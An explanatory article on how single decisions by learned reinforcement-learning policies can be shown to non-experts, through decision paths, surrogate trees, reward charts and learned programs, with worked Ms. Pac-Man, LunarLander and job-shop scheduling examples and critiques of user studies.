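# Visual explanations of one decision by a learned policy, for people who do not program

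## What it means to explain one decision to a non-expert

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The agent may be a robot, a character in a video game or the software that drives a car. Everything the policy receives as input at one moment is called the state. For a car on a motorway, the state might include the distance to the car ahead and whether the left lane is free, and the possible actions might be to keep going, slow down or change lanes.

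Engineers can write a policy by hand, but for hard tasks they usually let a computer find one by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a number called a reward after each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Nobody writes down why the car should change lanes in a given state. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to recover such reasons afterwards, or to build policies that are readable from the start. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject. Many of the field's tools are for engineers who want to find faults. A passenger who wonders why the car has just moved left is more likely to be a non-expert, meaning a person without training in programming or machine learning, whatever else they know.

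### Networks and programs

Many policies are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose numbers come from training. Anyone with access can look at those numbers, but no single number stands for a reason such as "the car ahead was too close". An alternative is a learned program, a policy that training or search produces as readable code, rules or a tree of tests. Here is a four-line program for the motorway, with the same logic drawn as a decision tree on the right.

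```
if gap ahead < 30 m:                   gap ahead < 30 m?
    if left lane free: change lane     ├─ yes: left lane free?
    else: slow down                    │       ├─ yes: change lane
else: keep going                       │       └─ no:  slow down


└─ no:  keep going
```

A decision tree is a branching set of tests in which each answer leads to the next test or to a final action. Suppose the gap is 22 metres and the left lane is free, so the answer to both tests is yes and the car changes lanes. Those two tests and their answers are the decision path for that state, and they are already a kind of explanation. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on learned programs that schedule work, bases its case for programs on the user's ability to step through a few conditions and trace the branch, which is hard to do with a neural network.

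Readable code can still be hard to understand. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, trained a program for CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The program has one if-else line and reaches the maximum score of 500. It computes

−0.16 − 0.31 × cart position − 2.1 × cart velocity − 6.6 × pole angle − 2.3 × pole angular velocity

and pushes the cart left if the result is above zero, right otherwise. Take a cart at rest in the middle of the track, with a motionless pole leaning 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right. The sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the cart goes right, underneath the leaning pole. A patient reader can check that arithmetic, but it takes some training to see from the weights how the cart will behave in general. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, ask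 for policies that are compact enough to read and simulate, meaning to work through in one's head, as well as explicit in form. The CartPole program is certainly short. For a non-expert it is probably harder to simulate than the four lines about the motorway, because every decision needs a weighted sum.

### One decision or the whole policy

A global explanation describes the whole policy, and a local explanation covers one decision. The same drawing can provide both. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that a designer can show the whole of a shallow decision tree, highlight a single path through it, or trace other paths to see what would have led to a different decision.

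The main reason to show a single path instead of the whole tree is that the path is much smaller. A tree in which every path runs through ten tests has 1,023 tests and 1,024 endings, which is too much for anyone to take in from a diagram, but the path for any one state has only ten tests. However, the path for a gap of 22 metres does not show a passenger what the car does at 80 metres.

A neural network has no such path to highlight. One alternative is to train a simpler model, often a decision tree, to copy the network's choices, and then explain this copy, called a surrogate. Saulières counts 34 works that build a surrogate for a policy, half of them using trees, and 54 in which the agent's own policy has a readable form. Only an explanation read off the policy itself describes the computation that produced the action. A surrogate usually arrives at the same action by a different computation,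 and its fidelity is the share of states in which the two actions match. Even when they match, the reasons may differ. For example, the surrogate could test whether the left lane is free while the network reacts to something that tends to go with a free lane, such as light traffic.

Researchers have argued for years over whether it is acceptable to explain a decision with a surrogate model that only approximates the original. Liao and Varshney report the objection that an approximation leaves out corner cases and may misdescribe what the original model computes. They reply that approximate rules can be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate what a system will do, whereas someone diagnosing a fault may need the actual causal chain. By that argument, a surrogate could be good enough for the passenger but not for the crash investigator, provided that both know it is an approximation.

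### The questions people ask

What counts as a good explanation also depends on the question. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users ask such systems. The version that Liao and Varshney describe has more than 50 questions in nine categories. Some are about the system as a whole, such as its training data or error rate. Those about a single decision apply easily to policies, and different pictures suit different questions.

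| Question | Asked about the car | A picture that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Why did it change lanes? | The decision path, highlighted in a tree or drawn as a flowchart; or a saliency map |
| Why not another? | Why didn't it just slow down? | Reward bars for the two actions, side by side |
| What would have changed it? | What would have kept it in its lane? | A counterfactual explanation, such as an altered camera image |
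| What if? | What if the left lane had been busy? | The other branch of the tree |

A flowchart uses questions and arrows to show a whole procedure or one path through it. A saliency map is a heat map of the input that shows which parts most affect the output. On a camera image, for example, the car ahead might be colored red. Reward bars show the result of reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected future score into named kinds of gain and loss, such as safety and travel time, so that a viewer can see on which of these changing lanes scores better than slowing down. A counterfactual explanation presents a similar input for which the model would have decided differently.

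The first two rows of the table are more similar than they look. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. In the motorway tree, which test is the right answer depends on the foil. If the passenger expected the car to keep going, the reason for the lane change is the short gap. If the passenger expected it to slow down, the reason is the free lane, because slowing down also requires a short gap. A saliency map that highlights both the car ahead and the empty lane doesn't show the passenger which one answers their question.

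Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two of its many causes as the explanation, and they find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them. For example, a passenger who is told "The car usually changes lanes in states like this one" may still ask why, even if the statement is true.

### Sound, complete and not overwhelming

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out three principles for explaining a learned model to people who do not program:

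- Be sound. Everything in the explanation should be true of the model, and the explanation should not present the model as simpler than it is.
- Be complete. The explanation should leave out nothing important about what information the model uses and how it uses it.
- Don't overwhelm. The explanation has to stay comprehensible and hold the person's attention.

The third principle conflicts with the other two, and Kulesza and colleagues give an example of each conflict. A designer can explain a neural network as if it were a decision tree, which is easier to follow but less sound, because the tree is a different model. A designer can also explain a model with 10,000 input features by showing only the ten that best separate the possible answers in each case. Every statement in that explanation may be true, but the explanation is incomplete. The larger the model, the more soundness or completeness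 a short explanation has to give up.

They handled this by keeping the model small. They built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages about hockey from messages about baseball. Its classifier weighs the words in a message and the number of messages already in each folder. It started with ten words, because their tests had shown that using up to 50 did not improve accuracy. With so few words, the explanation could list everything the classifier used. A compact learned program is attractive for the same reason, but a policy that drives from camera images may not be able to shrink that far without driving worse.

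None of the study's 77 participants had taken more than an introductory programming course. Forty worked for half an hour with the explanations and 37 with a version that had none. All then answered a questionnaire about how the classifier would sort new messages and why, and the group with explanations scored 52% higher on the reasons they gave. That is a large difference, but the study did not test the principles one by one. The group with explanations could also edit the classifier's words directly, and only they had a chart of important words during the questionnaire.

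The direct evidence for soundness and completeness comes from an earlier study by Kulesza and others, which had 17 non-expert participants according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). In Kulesza and colleagues' summary, people formed the most accurate picture of the system when they had the most complete explanations, and they distrusted the least sound explanations and so paid them less attention. This result is in tension with Miller's finding that people want one or two causes, although Miller's finding concerns what people expect from an explanation rather than what helps them understand a system. A decision path is one possible compromise, because it covers every test behind a single action and leaves out only the parts of the tree that the state never reached.

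### How studies measure success

Researchers who test explanations on people mostly rely on three measures. The first is the prediction task, in which participants say what the agent will do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it formally as picking the action π(s) from a list, given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E. Scoring is simple because the right answer is whatever the policy does. Guessing is a problem when there are few actions, as with CartPole, where a random guess is right half the time. The explanation also must not contain the action, so a decision path has to be shown without its last box. And an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, so knowing the next one tells a person rather little about where the agent is heading. In a related task, participants say which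 change to the state would alter the action. Decision trees do well there because people can run the changed state through the tests themselves.

Liao and Varshney relay a broader concern that people who can predict a model's output in an experiment do not necessarily make better decisions with its help. They may pay closer attention to an explanation in the experiment than they would at work, and using a system well also requires recognizing when its reasoning is wrong.

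Goal identification tests whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve beyond its next action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained several agents in the same video game, each with a different reward. Participants saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose that agent's goal from a list of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the motorway, one car might have learned to arrive early and another to save fuel. Both could change lanes in the same state, and a useful explanation would let a passenger tell them apart. The test has a definite right answer because the researchers set the rewards, but it takes more work because they have to train a separate agent for every goal.

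The third measure is self-rating. Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate, on five-point scales, their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals and how well they understood the explanation. Other studies ask about trust. Such questions are easy to ask and suit any kind of picture. The answers are opinions, as Gyevnar and Towers stress, and people can be badly wrong about their own understanding. Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings but pair them with a task that has a right answer.

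Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2024 review of user studies that found frequent inconsistencies in results on both trust and understanding, which it attributed mainly to differences in method. The choice of task also matters. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that artificial tasks, such as recommending recipes to aliens, are accessible to lay people and let researchers control for other influences, but that the results may not hold in real applications. Video games, the setting for much research on policies, presumably have the same advantages and drawback.

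Most methods for explaining policies have not had even that much testing. Saulières's survey, which has a 2024 cutoff, includes 238 papers that belong squarely to the field, and only 55 of them included a user study. The survey lists ten works, about 4% of the total, under visual analysis of a policy. Adding the 32 works on saliency maps, which it lists separately, brings the share to roughly one in six. This undercounts visual explanations, because the survey puts reward charts, altered game screens and drawings of trees under other headings. Five of the ten works on visual analysis are interactive toolkits, four of them for experts debugging an agent. The fifth toolkit, PolicyExplainer, has a panel that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" by showing which features of the state influenced the choice of action.

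## A Ms. Pac-Man decision traced through a learned tree

Ms. Pac-Man is an Atari maze game in which the player eats pellets and fruit while avoiding ghosts. A neural network can learn to play it from the screen. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trains a decision tree to copy such a network and marks one path through the tree in red. The drawing is precise, but a non-expert can learn very little from it because the quantities the tree tests have no names.

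### Training a tree to copy a network

Qian and colleagues first trained the network by reinforcement learning. They then let it play 1,000 complete games, called episodes, and recorded the state and the chosen action at every step. Each state is a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A tree that tested single pixels would be unreadable, so the researchers passed each state through image-processing layers that condense it to 16 numbers, called features. Each record in the dataset pairs these 16 features with the network's action, one of nine possible actions.

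A standard algorithm builds the tree from this dataset, starting at the top. It compares many tests of the form "is feature 13 at most 0.81?" and keeps the one that best separates records with different actions. The test divides the records into two groups, and the algorithm repeats the search within each group. Each branch ends with the action most common among the records that reach it.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which fitted its Ms. Pac-Man trees to only 36 states. There was one state for each pair of actions, chosen because the network seemed undecided between the two. The 2026 version uses every recorded state, so that the tree reflects how the agent ordinarily plays. Both versions also calculate Shapley values, which measure how much each feature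 contributes to the network's choice, averaged over all combinations of the other features. In *ReShap* these values help to describe the network but are not used to fit the tree.

### Three tests and an action

The red path for one Ms. Pac-Man state runs through three tests:

```
feature 13 at most 0.81?     value  6.81     no   → go right
feature 7 at most 1.97?      value  0.00     yes  → go left
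feature 11 at most 20.08?    value 11.71     yes  → go left
take action 7
```

The path is exact in the sense that anyone who can compare two numbers can follow it and arrive at the same action. The ending holds 76,141 of the recorded states, and the network took action 7 in 75,899 of them, or 99.7%. However, the printed trees stop after three tests to keep them legible, while the scores come from the full trees. The full tree may therefore apply further tests to this state, to separate out the 242 states where the network took a different action.

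A non-expert who asks why Ms. Pac-Man made this move learns that feature 13 was above 0.81. Feature 13 emerged from training, and nobody gave it a meaning. It might respond to a nearby ghost, a corridor full of pellets or some mixture with no name. The example also gives the action only as a number. Nor can a non-expert use the tree to see what would have changed the move, because nobody could picture a screen from "feature 7 above 1.97". Qian and colleagues list the missing meanings as a limitation and plan to name the features using models that link images with text.

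The same method produces a much more readable path when the features already have names. In LunarLander, a simulated craft must land softly between two flags. The craft is described by eight physical quantities, including its position, speed and tilt. In one of the paper's examples, the vertical velocity is −0.580 and the rate of rotation is −0.050. The tree tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, whether the rate of rotation is at most 0.02 and whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. All three are true, so the action is to fire the main engine. A reader could take this to mean roughly "the craft was falling fast, so the engine fired to slow it down". The third test makes the first redundant.

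### How closely the tree copies the network

How far these paths describe the network as well as the tree depends partly on the tree's fidelity, which Qian and colleagues calculate as follows:

F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{π_tree(s) = π_network(s)}

The sum runs over all states s in the set S. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the tree and the network choose the same action in that state and 0 if they don't.

High fidelity is sometimes easy to get. One of the networks, trained with an algorithm called A2C, chose action 8 in all 173,506 of its recorded Ms. Pac-Man states. The tree that copies it is a single box containing action 8. The tree matches the network in every one of these states, but its diagram gives no reason for choosing that action. The researchers treat this case as uninformative.

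They put more weight on return, the total reward a tree earns when it plays in the network's place. The other two Ms. Pac-Man networks were trained with the algorithms PPO and DQN, and the trees that copy them earned almost exactly the same return as the networks. The red path comes from the PPO tree, so that copy at least plays this game about as well as the original.

The results were worse on LunarLander, where the tree that copies the DQN network chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. The researchers also tried logistic regression, a surrogate that calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest result. It matched the network's action in fewer states, 73.0%, but earned 198.4% of the network's return.

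Part of the reason is probably that some states matter more than others, since a wrong engine burst does more harm just above the ground than high up. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, because one wrong burst may carry the lander into states the network never visited, where the tree has no records to learn from. Qian and colleagues had already found the opposite mismatch in 2025, when a tree for the game RoadRunner agreed with its network on only 54.7% of states but still outscored it.

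For a diagram of a single decision, the tree's agreement with the agent matters more than the tree's return. In 22% of the LunarLander states, the path through the tree ends in an action that the agent did not take, so a diagram of that path would show a decision the agent never made. A program can easily avoid this by comparing the two actions before drawing the diagram.

The low return suggests that the tree should not be used for more than one decision at a time. If the disagreements were independent, the tree would match the agent ten times in a row only about 8% of the time. Real disagreements probably come in clusters, which would make long matching runs more common, but a person who used the tree to predict a whole landing would still often be wrong. A high return does not guarantee a match either, because a surrogate that gets twice the agent's return must be doing something the agent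 does not.

### Following the tree and understanding the agent

Qian and colleagues also tested the Ms. Pac-Man tree on 50 people. For each of four states, participants saw the tree with the state's feature values and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would rely on them fully).

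The paper concludes that the method preserves comprehensibility and trust. It charts the answers, response times and trust ratings but gives no averages in the text, and it reports no comparison with another explanation or with no explanation. The study can therefore show whether people can read the tree, but not whether the tree helps them more than something else would.

It is also unclear which tree the participants read, but it was probably an older one, based on 36 states, that Qian and colleagues published in 2025. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000. They can't be answered from the printed tree, which begins with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81. They do fit the older tree, which tests feature 12, then 4, then 2, with thresholds of 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608. The second question, for example, gives values of 6,892.513, 765.015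 and 6,187.522 for those features. All three are below their thresholds, so the answer is action 7.

Answering that question takes three comparisons of numbers. A person could get all four questions right without knowing that the game has ghosts in it. The correct answer is whatever the tree does, even where the network would do something else. A perfect score would therefore show that someone can follow the tree, but not that they understand the agent well enough to predict its move on a new screen without seeing the tree, or to tell what it was trying to achieve.

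There is also little evidence about non-experts. All 30 participants in the 2025 study, which used the same task, had training in reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper charts its participants' education and experience with reinforcement learning but does not report separate results for people with no such experience.

### Putting a path into words

Some researchers have a large language model turn the path into ordinary sentences. *ReShap* includes a prompt for a model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to trace the path and translate it into a reason that fits the game. For the red path, the model wrote that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. It was given no names, so it could only repeat the comparisons. It also described the agent as highly certain in this state because of the 99.7%, but that figure is the share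 of records at the ending in which the network took action 7, not a measure of how sure the network was in any one of them.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, began with features people can read. Their main setting is a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where a medic saves victims and an engineer clears rubble. The state records where the agents are, where they have found rubble and victims, and which rooms they have explored.

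The method has three steps. The first fits a tree to the agent's behavior with a procedure called DAgger, which is meant to limit the build-up of mistakes. The tree acts, the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and the tree is retrained with these examples added to its data. The second step finds the path through the tree for the decision in question and turns each test along it into a sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The third step puts these sentences into a prompt for a language model, along with a description of the game, a note on what the path means and three sample explanations by a human expert.

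The system explains a decision only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This prevents it from explaining actions the agent didn't take. But in a version of Pacman with named features, such as whether there is food to the south, the tree matched the agent 77.9% of the time, so more than one decision in five would get no explanation.

In one of the expert's samples, the path behind a single move by the engineer contains 32 conditions. Most of them rule something out, such as a certain room containing rubble or the engineer being in it, and many probably made no difference to the move. The expert condensed the path into a short explanation that the engineer goes east because there is rubble two rooms away, and that it seems to be looking for rubble to clear. The goal is the expert's inference, since the path contains only conditions.

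Such inferences can be right when the path shows what the agent pays attention to. Zhang and colleagues checked this with hand-written agents whose strategies they knew. They picked states in which an agent that explores first and an agent that clears rubble first would make the same move. Given the decision path, OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, recognized the exploring strategy in 90% of 20 such cases. Given samples of the agent's past behavior instead, or no information about its behavior, it was never right. It wrongly assumed that the agent was clearing rubble, which is a sensible strategy.

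The researchers then ran a study with 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent in the rescue game, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They saw explanations of four kinds:

- a language model's account of the decision path
- the same path as a plain list of sentences
- a language model's account based on samples of the agent's past behavior
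- an explanation by a human expert.

People predicted significantly better with the narrated path than with the plain list, the account of past behavior or no explanation at all. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix attach the same three odds ratios (about 4, 14 and 18) to different comparisons. Even the smallest would raise someone from 50% correct to 80%. The plain list contains the same tests as the narrated path, so people evidently gained from having a language model select and interpret them. None of the explanations was a drawing, and a diagram of the same path might have done better than the list.

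Participants did not predict significantly differently with the narrated path than with the expert's explanation, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. When participants compared explanations side by side, they preferred the expert's version to the narrated path and the narrated path to the plain list. They had no clear preference between the narrated path and the account of past behavior, even though they predicted much less accurately with the latter. In interviews, some said they could tell that this account did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might have been true of a different agent.

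A language model may also invent facts or reasons. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations by hand, they found far fewer inventions in those based on a decision path. They also asked participants to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations they read. The marks had no significant relation to the actual errors, and the researchers concluded that people cannot reliably detect invented information. That conclusion may be too strong, because the odds ratio was 1.62 and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.26 to 10. A larger study could still find that people notice many of the errors. The actual errors also had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the next move, so a correct prediction is no sign that the reason someone read was true. The researchers recommend preventing such errors at the source instead of relying on readers to catch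 them.

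## A factory scheduler whose policy is a program

In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the diagram showed a path through a copy of the agent. If the agent's own policy is a program, no copy is needed. *Scheduling That Speaks* presents ProRL, a system that finds such programs for deciding the order in which a workshop does its jobs.

### Which job goes next

Suppose a workshop has 30 jobs and 10 machines. Each job is a list of operations in a fixed order, and each operation needs one particular machine for a known time. A machine can do only one operation at a time, so jobs have to wait. The job shop scheduling problem is to choose a start time for every operation so that the last one finishes as early as possible. That finishing time is called the makespan.

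Factories often rely on simple dispatching rules to choose the next job. ProRL's programs use five of them:

- FIFO (first in, first out) takes the job that arrived earliest.
- SPT (shortest processing time) takes the job whose next operation is shortest.
- MOR (most operations remaining) takes the job with the most operations left.
- MWR (most work remaining) takes the job with the most processing time left.
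- LOR (least operations remaining) takes the job with the fewest operations left.

At each step the program picks a rule, and the rule picks the job. The paper prints this program:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    use MWR
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    use LOR
else:
    use SPT
```

A worker who asks why job 12 went next can therefore be told that it had the most work left, which anyone can follow. Explaining why the program used the most-work-remaining (MWR) rule at that moment requires the weighted sum.

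ProRL searches for a program by making random changes to its structure, such as swapping one rule for another or regrowing a branch. For each new structure, it tunes the weights with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next weights to try. It keeps the best program and starts again from there. The only feedback is the makespan of each simulated schedule. The researchers allowed at most four levels of tests, partly because large programs are hard to read.

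They trained a separate program for each benchmark problem, using 10,000 simulated schedules for each. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' makespans averaged 1.02% above the best known, compared with 8.31% for always using MWR and 7.06% for a neural network that chose among the same five rules. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the programs averaged 9.14% above the best known and the network 16.96%. A conventional solver given an hour per problem came within 0.02% on these smaller problems, but it produces only a schedule, not a rule that a person could inspect.

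### One decision in numbers

The five symbols in the program stand for features of the workshop's current state, each a ratio between 0 and 1. Three have "balance" in their names, which is misleading because a high value means the times being compared are uneven. Each of these three is the gap between the longest and shortest times in a set, divided by the longest.

| Symbol | What it measures | Invented example | Value |
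|---|---|---|---|
| LD, machine load balance | How much load differs between machines, where a machine's load counts only its shortest operation | 40 and 20 minutes | 0.5 |
| AM, available machine ratio | Share of machines that are free | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| AO, available operation ratio | Share of operations that are available | 24 of 30 | 0.8 |
| JD, job remaining time balance | How much the work left differs between jobs | 100 and 70 minutes | 0.3 |
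| ST, shortest operation remaining time balance | How much the operations still to be scheduled differ in length | 50 and 20 minutes | 0.6 |

The paper does not define the total in AO. The example counts only each job's next operation, because the later ones can't start yet. If the total included every operation in the workshop, AO could hardly reach 0.8.

With these values the first test gives

1.00 + 0.395 − 0.336 + 0.960 − 0.252 − 1.104 = 0.663

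The result is above zero, so the program uses MWR. A diagram could draw this test as bars that add up, each starting where the last one ended:

```

0         1         2
fixed starting value             +1.000  ██████████
uneven machine load (LD 0.5)     +0.395            ████
machines free (AM 0.4)           -0.336             ░░░
operations available (AO 0.8)    +0.960             ██████████
uneven work left (JD 0.3)        -0.252                    ░░░
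uneven operations (ST 0.6)       -1.104         ░░░░░░░░░░░
total                            +0.663  ███████
```

Solid bars move the total toward MWR and shaded bars move it away. A viewer can see, without multiplying anything, that the uneven lengths of the operations were the strongest reason against MWR. The longest solid bar is a constant that adds the same amount toward MWR in every state of the workshop, and without it the listed reasons would not sum to the total.

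The chart also helps show what would have changed the decision. If ST were 1.0 and everything else stayed the same, the total would be −0.073 and the program would not use MWR. The second test would then give 1.38, so the program would use LOR. However, ST can only reach 1.0 if some operation takes no time. The program switches rules when ST is about 0.96, so the shortest operation would have to take less than two minutes when the longest takes 50.

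Even that is too simple, because the features depend on each other. In the example, the 20-minute operation that sets ST could also set the lower figure in LD. Cutting it to one minute would then raise ST to 0.98 and LD to 0.975. With the other three values unchanged, the total would be 0.34, and the program would still use MWR. A label such as "would have switched at ST 0.96" is true of the formula but can describe a combination of values that no workshop could have.

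### A forerunner for novice programmers

Debugging tools have drawn pictures of single program runs for decades. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a tool that lets programmers ask "why did" and "why didn't" questions about what they just saw on the screen. Ko and Myers built it for Alice, a programming environment where people make animated 3D worlds by dragging tiles of code into place.

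In the main example of the Whyline, a woman called Ellen is making a Pac-Man game. Pac is supposed to shrink when the ghost touches him, but he doesn't. Ellen presses a "why" button and picks the question "Why didn't Pac resize .5?" from menus. The Whyline then shows a timeline with the test that prevented the shrinking and the earlier event that decided its result. Arrows marked true or false show a test's result, and other arrows show the values it used. Ellen sees that Pac had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing him. She can also drag a cursor along the timeline to replay the game, or double-click an event to see what caused it.

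The timeline can be this short because of program slicing, which works backwards from one result to the instructions that could have affected it. A dynamic slice covers only the run that took place, unlike a static slice, which covers every run the code allows. Even a dynamic slice can be long, so the answer to a "why did" question begins with at most two tests and the events that set their values.

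Ko and Myers had earlier observed programmers working in Alice and found that 68% of their questions were "why didn't" questions. This fits Miller's finding that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In the workshop, the question would probably be why job 7 did not go next.

To test the Whyline, Ko and Myers gave master's students in human-computer interaction 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with six required behaviors. The students' programming experience ranged from beginner's Visual Basic to extensive C++ and Java. The five who had the Whyline completed 3.2 of the six behaviors on average, against 2.25 for the four who did not. Ko and Myers also compared six debugging problems that came up almost identically with and without the tool, and people with the Whyline solved them 7.8 times faster on average.

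The groups were tiny and came from two separate studies, and the tool improved between sessions in the second. The students were also debugging programs they had written themselves, so they knew what the code was meant to do, an advantage nobody has with a learned program.

### From a program run to a diagram

Making a similar picture of one decision by a learned program would take five steps, and tools exist for most of them.

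1. **Record each test and its values.** The Whyline stores every value that an Alice program sets or uses as it runs. Gaßner (2026), in *Abstract Computation over First-Order Structures Extras*, distinguishes program paths, which are all the routes that the code allows on paper, from computation paths, which a machine really takes for some input. An explanation of one decision needs the computation path for that state. For the workshop, it is a single test with a total of 0.663.
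2. **Drop code that could not have affected the action.** The Whyline does this by dynamic slicing. The scheduling example has nothing to drop, because the second test never ran.
3. **Replace variable names with phrases.** Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, have a language model write each decision rule as code with a short description beside it. One of their rules checks whether a startup founder attended a top-50 university and has already taken a company public or sold one. The system is a classifier that screens founders for investors, but the same format would work for a policy.
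4. **Draw the path.** The Whyline draws it as a timeline. Gaßner shows that any such path can also be a walk through a flowchart, with "yes" and "no" on the arrows.
5. **Mark what would have switched each test.** The Whyline goes part of the way, since it shows which test blocked an action, but it does not calculate what values would have let the action through. No published system seems to do this for a learned program.

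The third step is easy to get wrong. ProRL's developers asked ChatGPT-4.1 to explain their program, and its summary recommended MWR when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". If "resources" means machines, the advice is backwards, because LD has a positive weight, so uneven machine loads favor MWR. *Scheduling That Speaks* suggests automatically checking that an explanation mentions only features in the program and gets the sign of each weight right. Such a check might have caught this error if it could tell which feature "resources" referred to.

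ProRL's programs contain only if-else tests, so their paths are short. Other learned programs also have loops, helper functions or memory, and each makes the diagram harder to draw.

A loop repeats the same instructions until a test fails. In Karel the Robot, a simple world for teaching programming, a learned program may make the robot keep turning right and moving as long as it finds markers on the ground. The record then contains the same test once for every pass. A flowchart can draw the loop once and print the number of passes next to it, but this hides the values in each pass.

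A helper function is a named piece of code that the main program calls, such as one that checks whether a submarine's oxygen is low. The diagram can show the call as one box with a readable label, but this hides the threshold for "low". The Alice version of the Whyline ignored functions. In 2009, Ko and Myers's *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* presented a version for professional developers that collapses calls and lets people open them. Developers who used it to investigate two real bug reports succeeded about three times as often as those with a standard debugger, and were about twice as fast.

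A program with memory stores a value at one step and uses it at a later one. For example, a program for getting out of a tight parking space could store whether the car is going forward or backing up. The reason for an action may then lie several steps in the past, and a path through the current state alone would show only that the stored value was "backing up". The diagram has to go back to the step where the program stored that value, as Ellen's timeline went back to the big dot.

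### Rules that choose a skill

Another way to keep the path short is to let the program make only the broad decisions. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, describe a system called NEXUS, in which readable rules choose a skill and a neural network carries it out. The rules form a meta-policy, a policy that chooses among other policies. For Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that rescues divers, they amount to this:

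```
if oxygen is low or all divers are collected:  surface
else if an enemy is close:                     fight enemies
else if a diver is available:                  rescue divers
else:                                          fight enemies
```

The researchers require that the conditions never overlap. Since the last line covers every remaining case, exactly one rule applies in each state, and anyone can trace the choice of skill to that rule. But the rules are exclusive only because of their order. The second rule's full condition is that an enemy is close, oxygen is not low and some divers are still missing. A diagram showing only "an enemy is close, so fight" would lead a viewer to predict the wrong skill when oxygen is low.

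A decision takes three checks on average, compared with 23.56 in NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose each move. Emunds and colleagues note that three is well within what people can hold in working memory. But the count leaves out the neural network that steers the submarine. The rules can explain why the submarine is surfacing, but not why it went left on the way up.

A language model can write the Seaquest rules from the game's manual, and a person then checks and adjusts them. Training teaches only the skills, so these rules are also not a learned program in the usual sense. In a second version of NEXUS, several rules can apply at once, and a trained network picks among the skills they allow. That version is more flexible, but the researchers describe its choices as only partly interpretable. The researchers have not tested either version on people.

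### How readable the programs are

Evidence that people can read learned programs was mostly anecdotal until Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed the LINT score in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*. One language model describes a program's behavior in ordinary language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. A second checks that the description follows these restrictions, and a third tries to rebuild the program from the description alone. In one version, the score is the share of states in which the original and rebuilt programs choose the same action. The idea is that a program is readable if one person can describe it well enough for another to recreate it.

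As expected, the score fell when the researchers added useless code. For programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, it fell from 0.72 to 0.65 with short additions and to 0.58 with longer ones. This also suggests that removing irrelevant code, the second step above, is worthwhile.

They then compared the score with the judgments of 60 people who read MicroRTS programs and 33 who read programs for Karel the Robot. Participants rated how interpretable each program was, from 1 to 5, and picked the video they thought matched its behavior. The LINT score had a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with choosing the right video was lower, at 0.20 for Karel and 0.13 for MicroRTS. About two thirds of participants chose the right video for a Karel program that scored just 0.016, nearly as many as for a program that scored 0.63. Some said they found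 it easy to rule out the wrong videos, so the number of correct choices may overstate how well participants understood the code.

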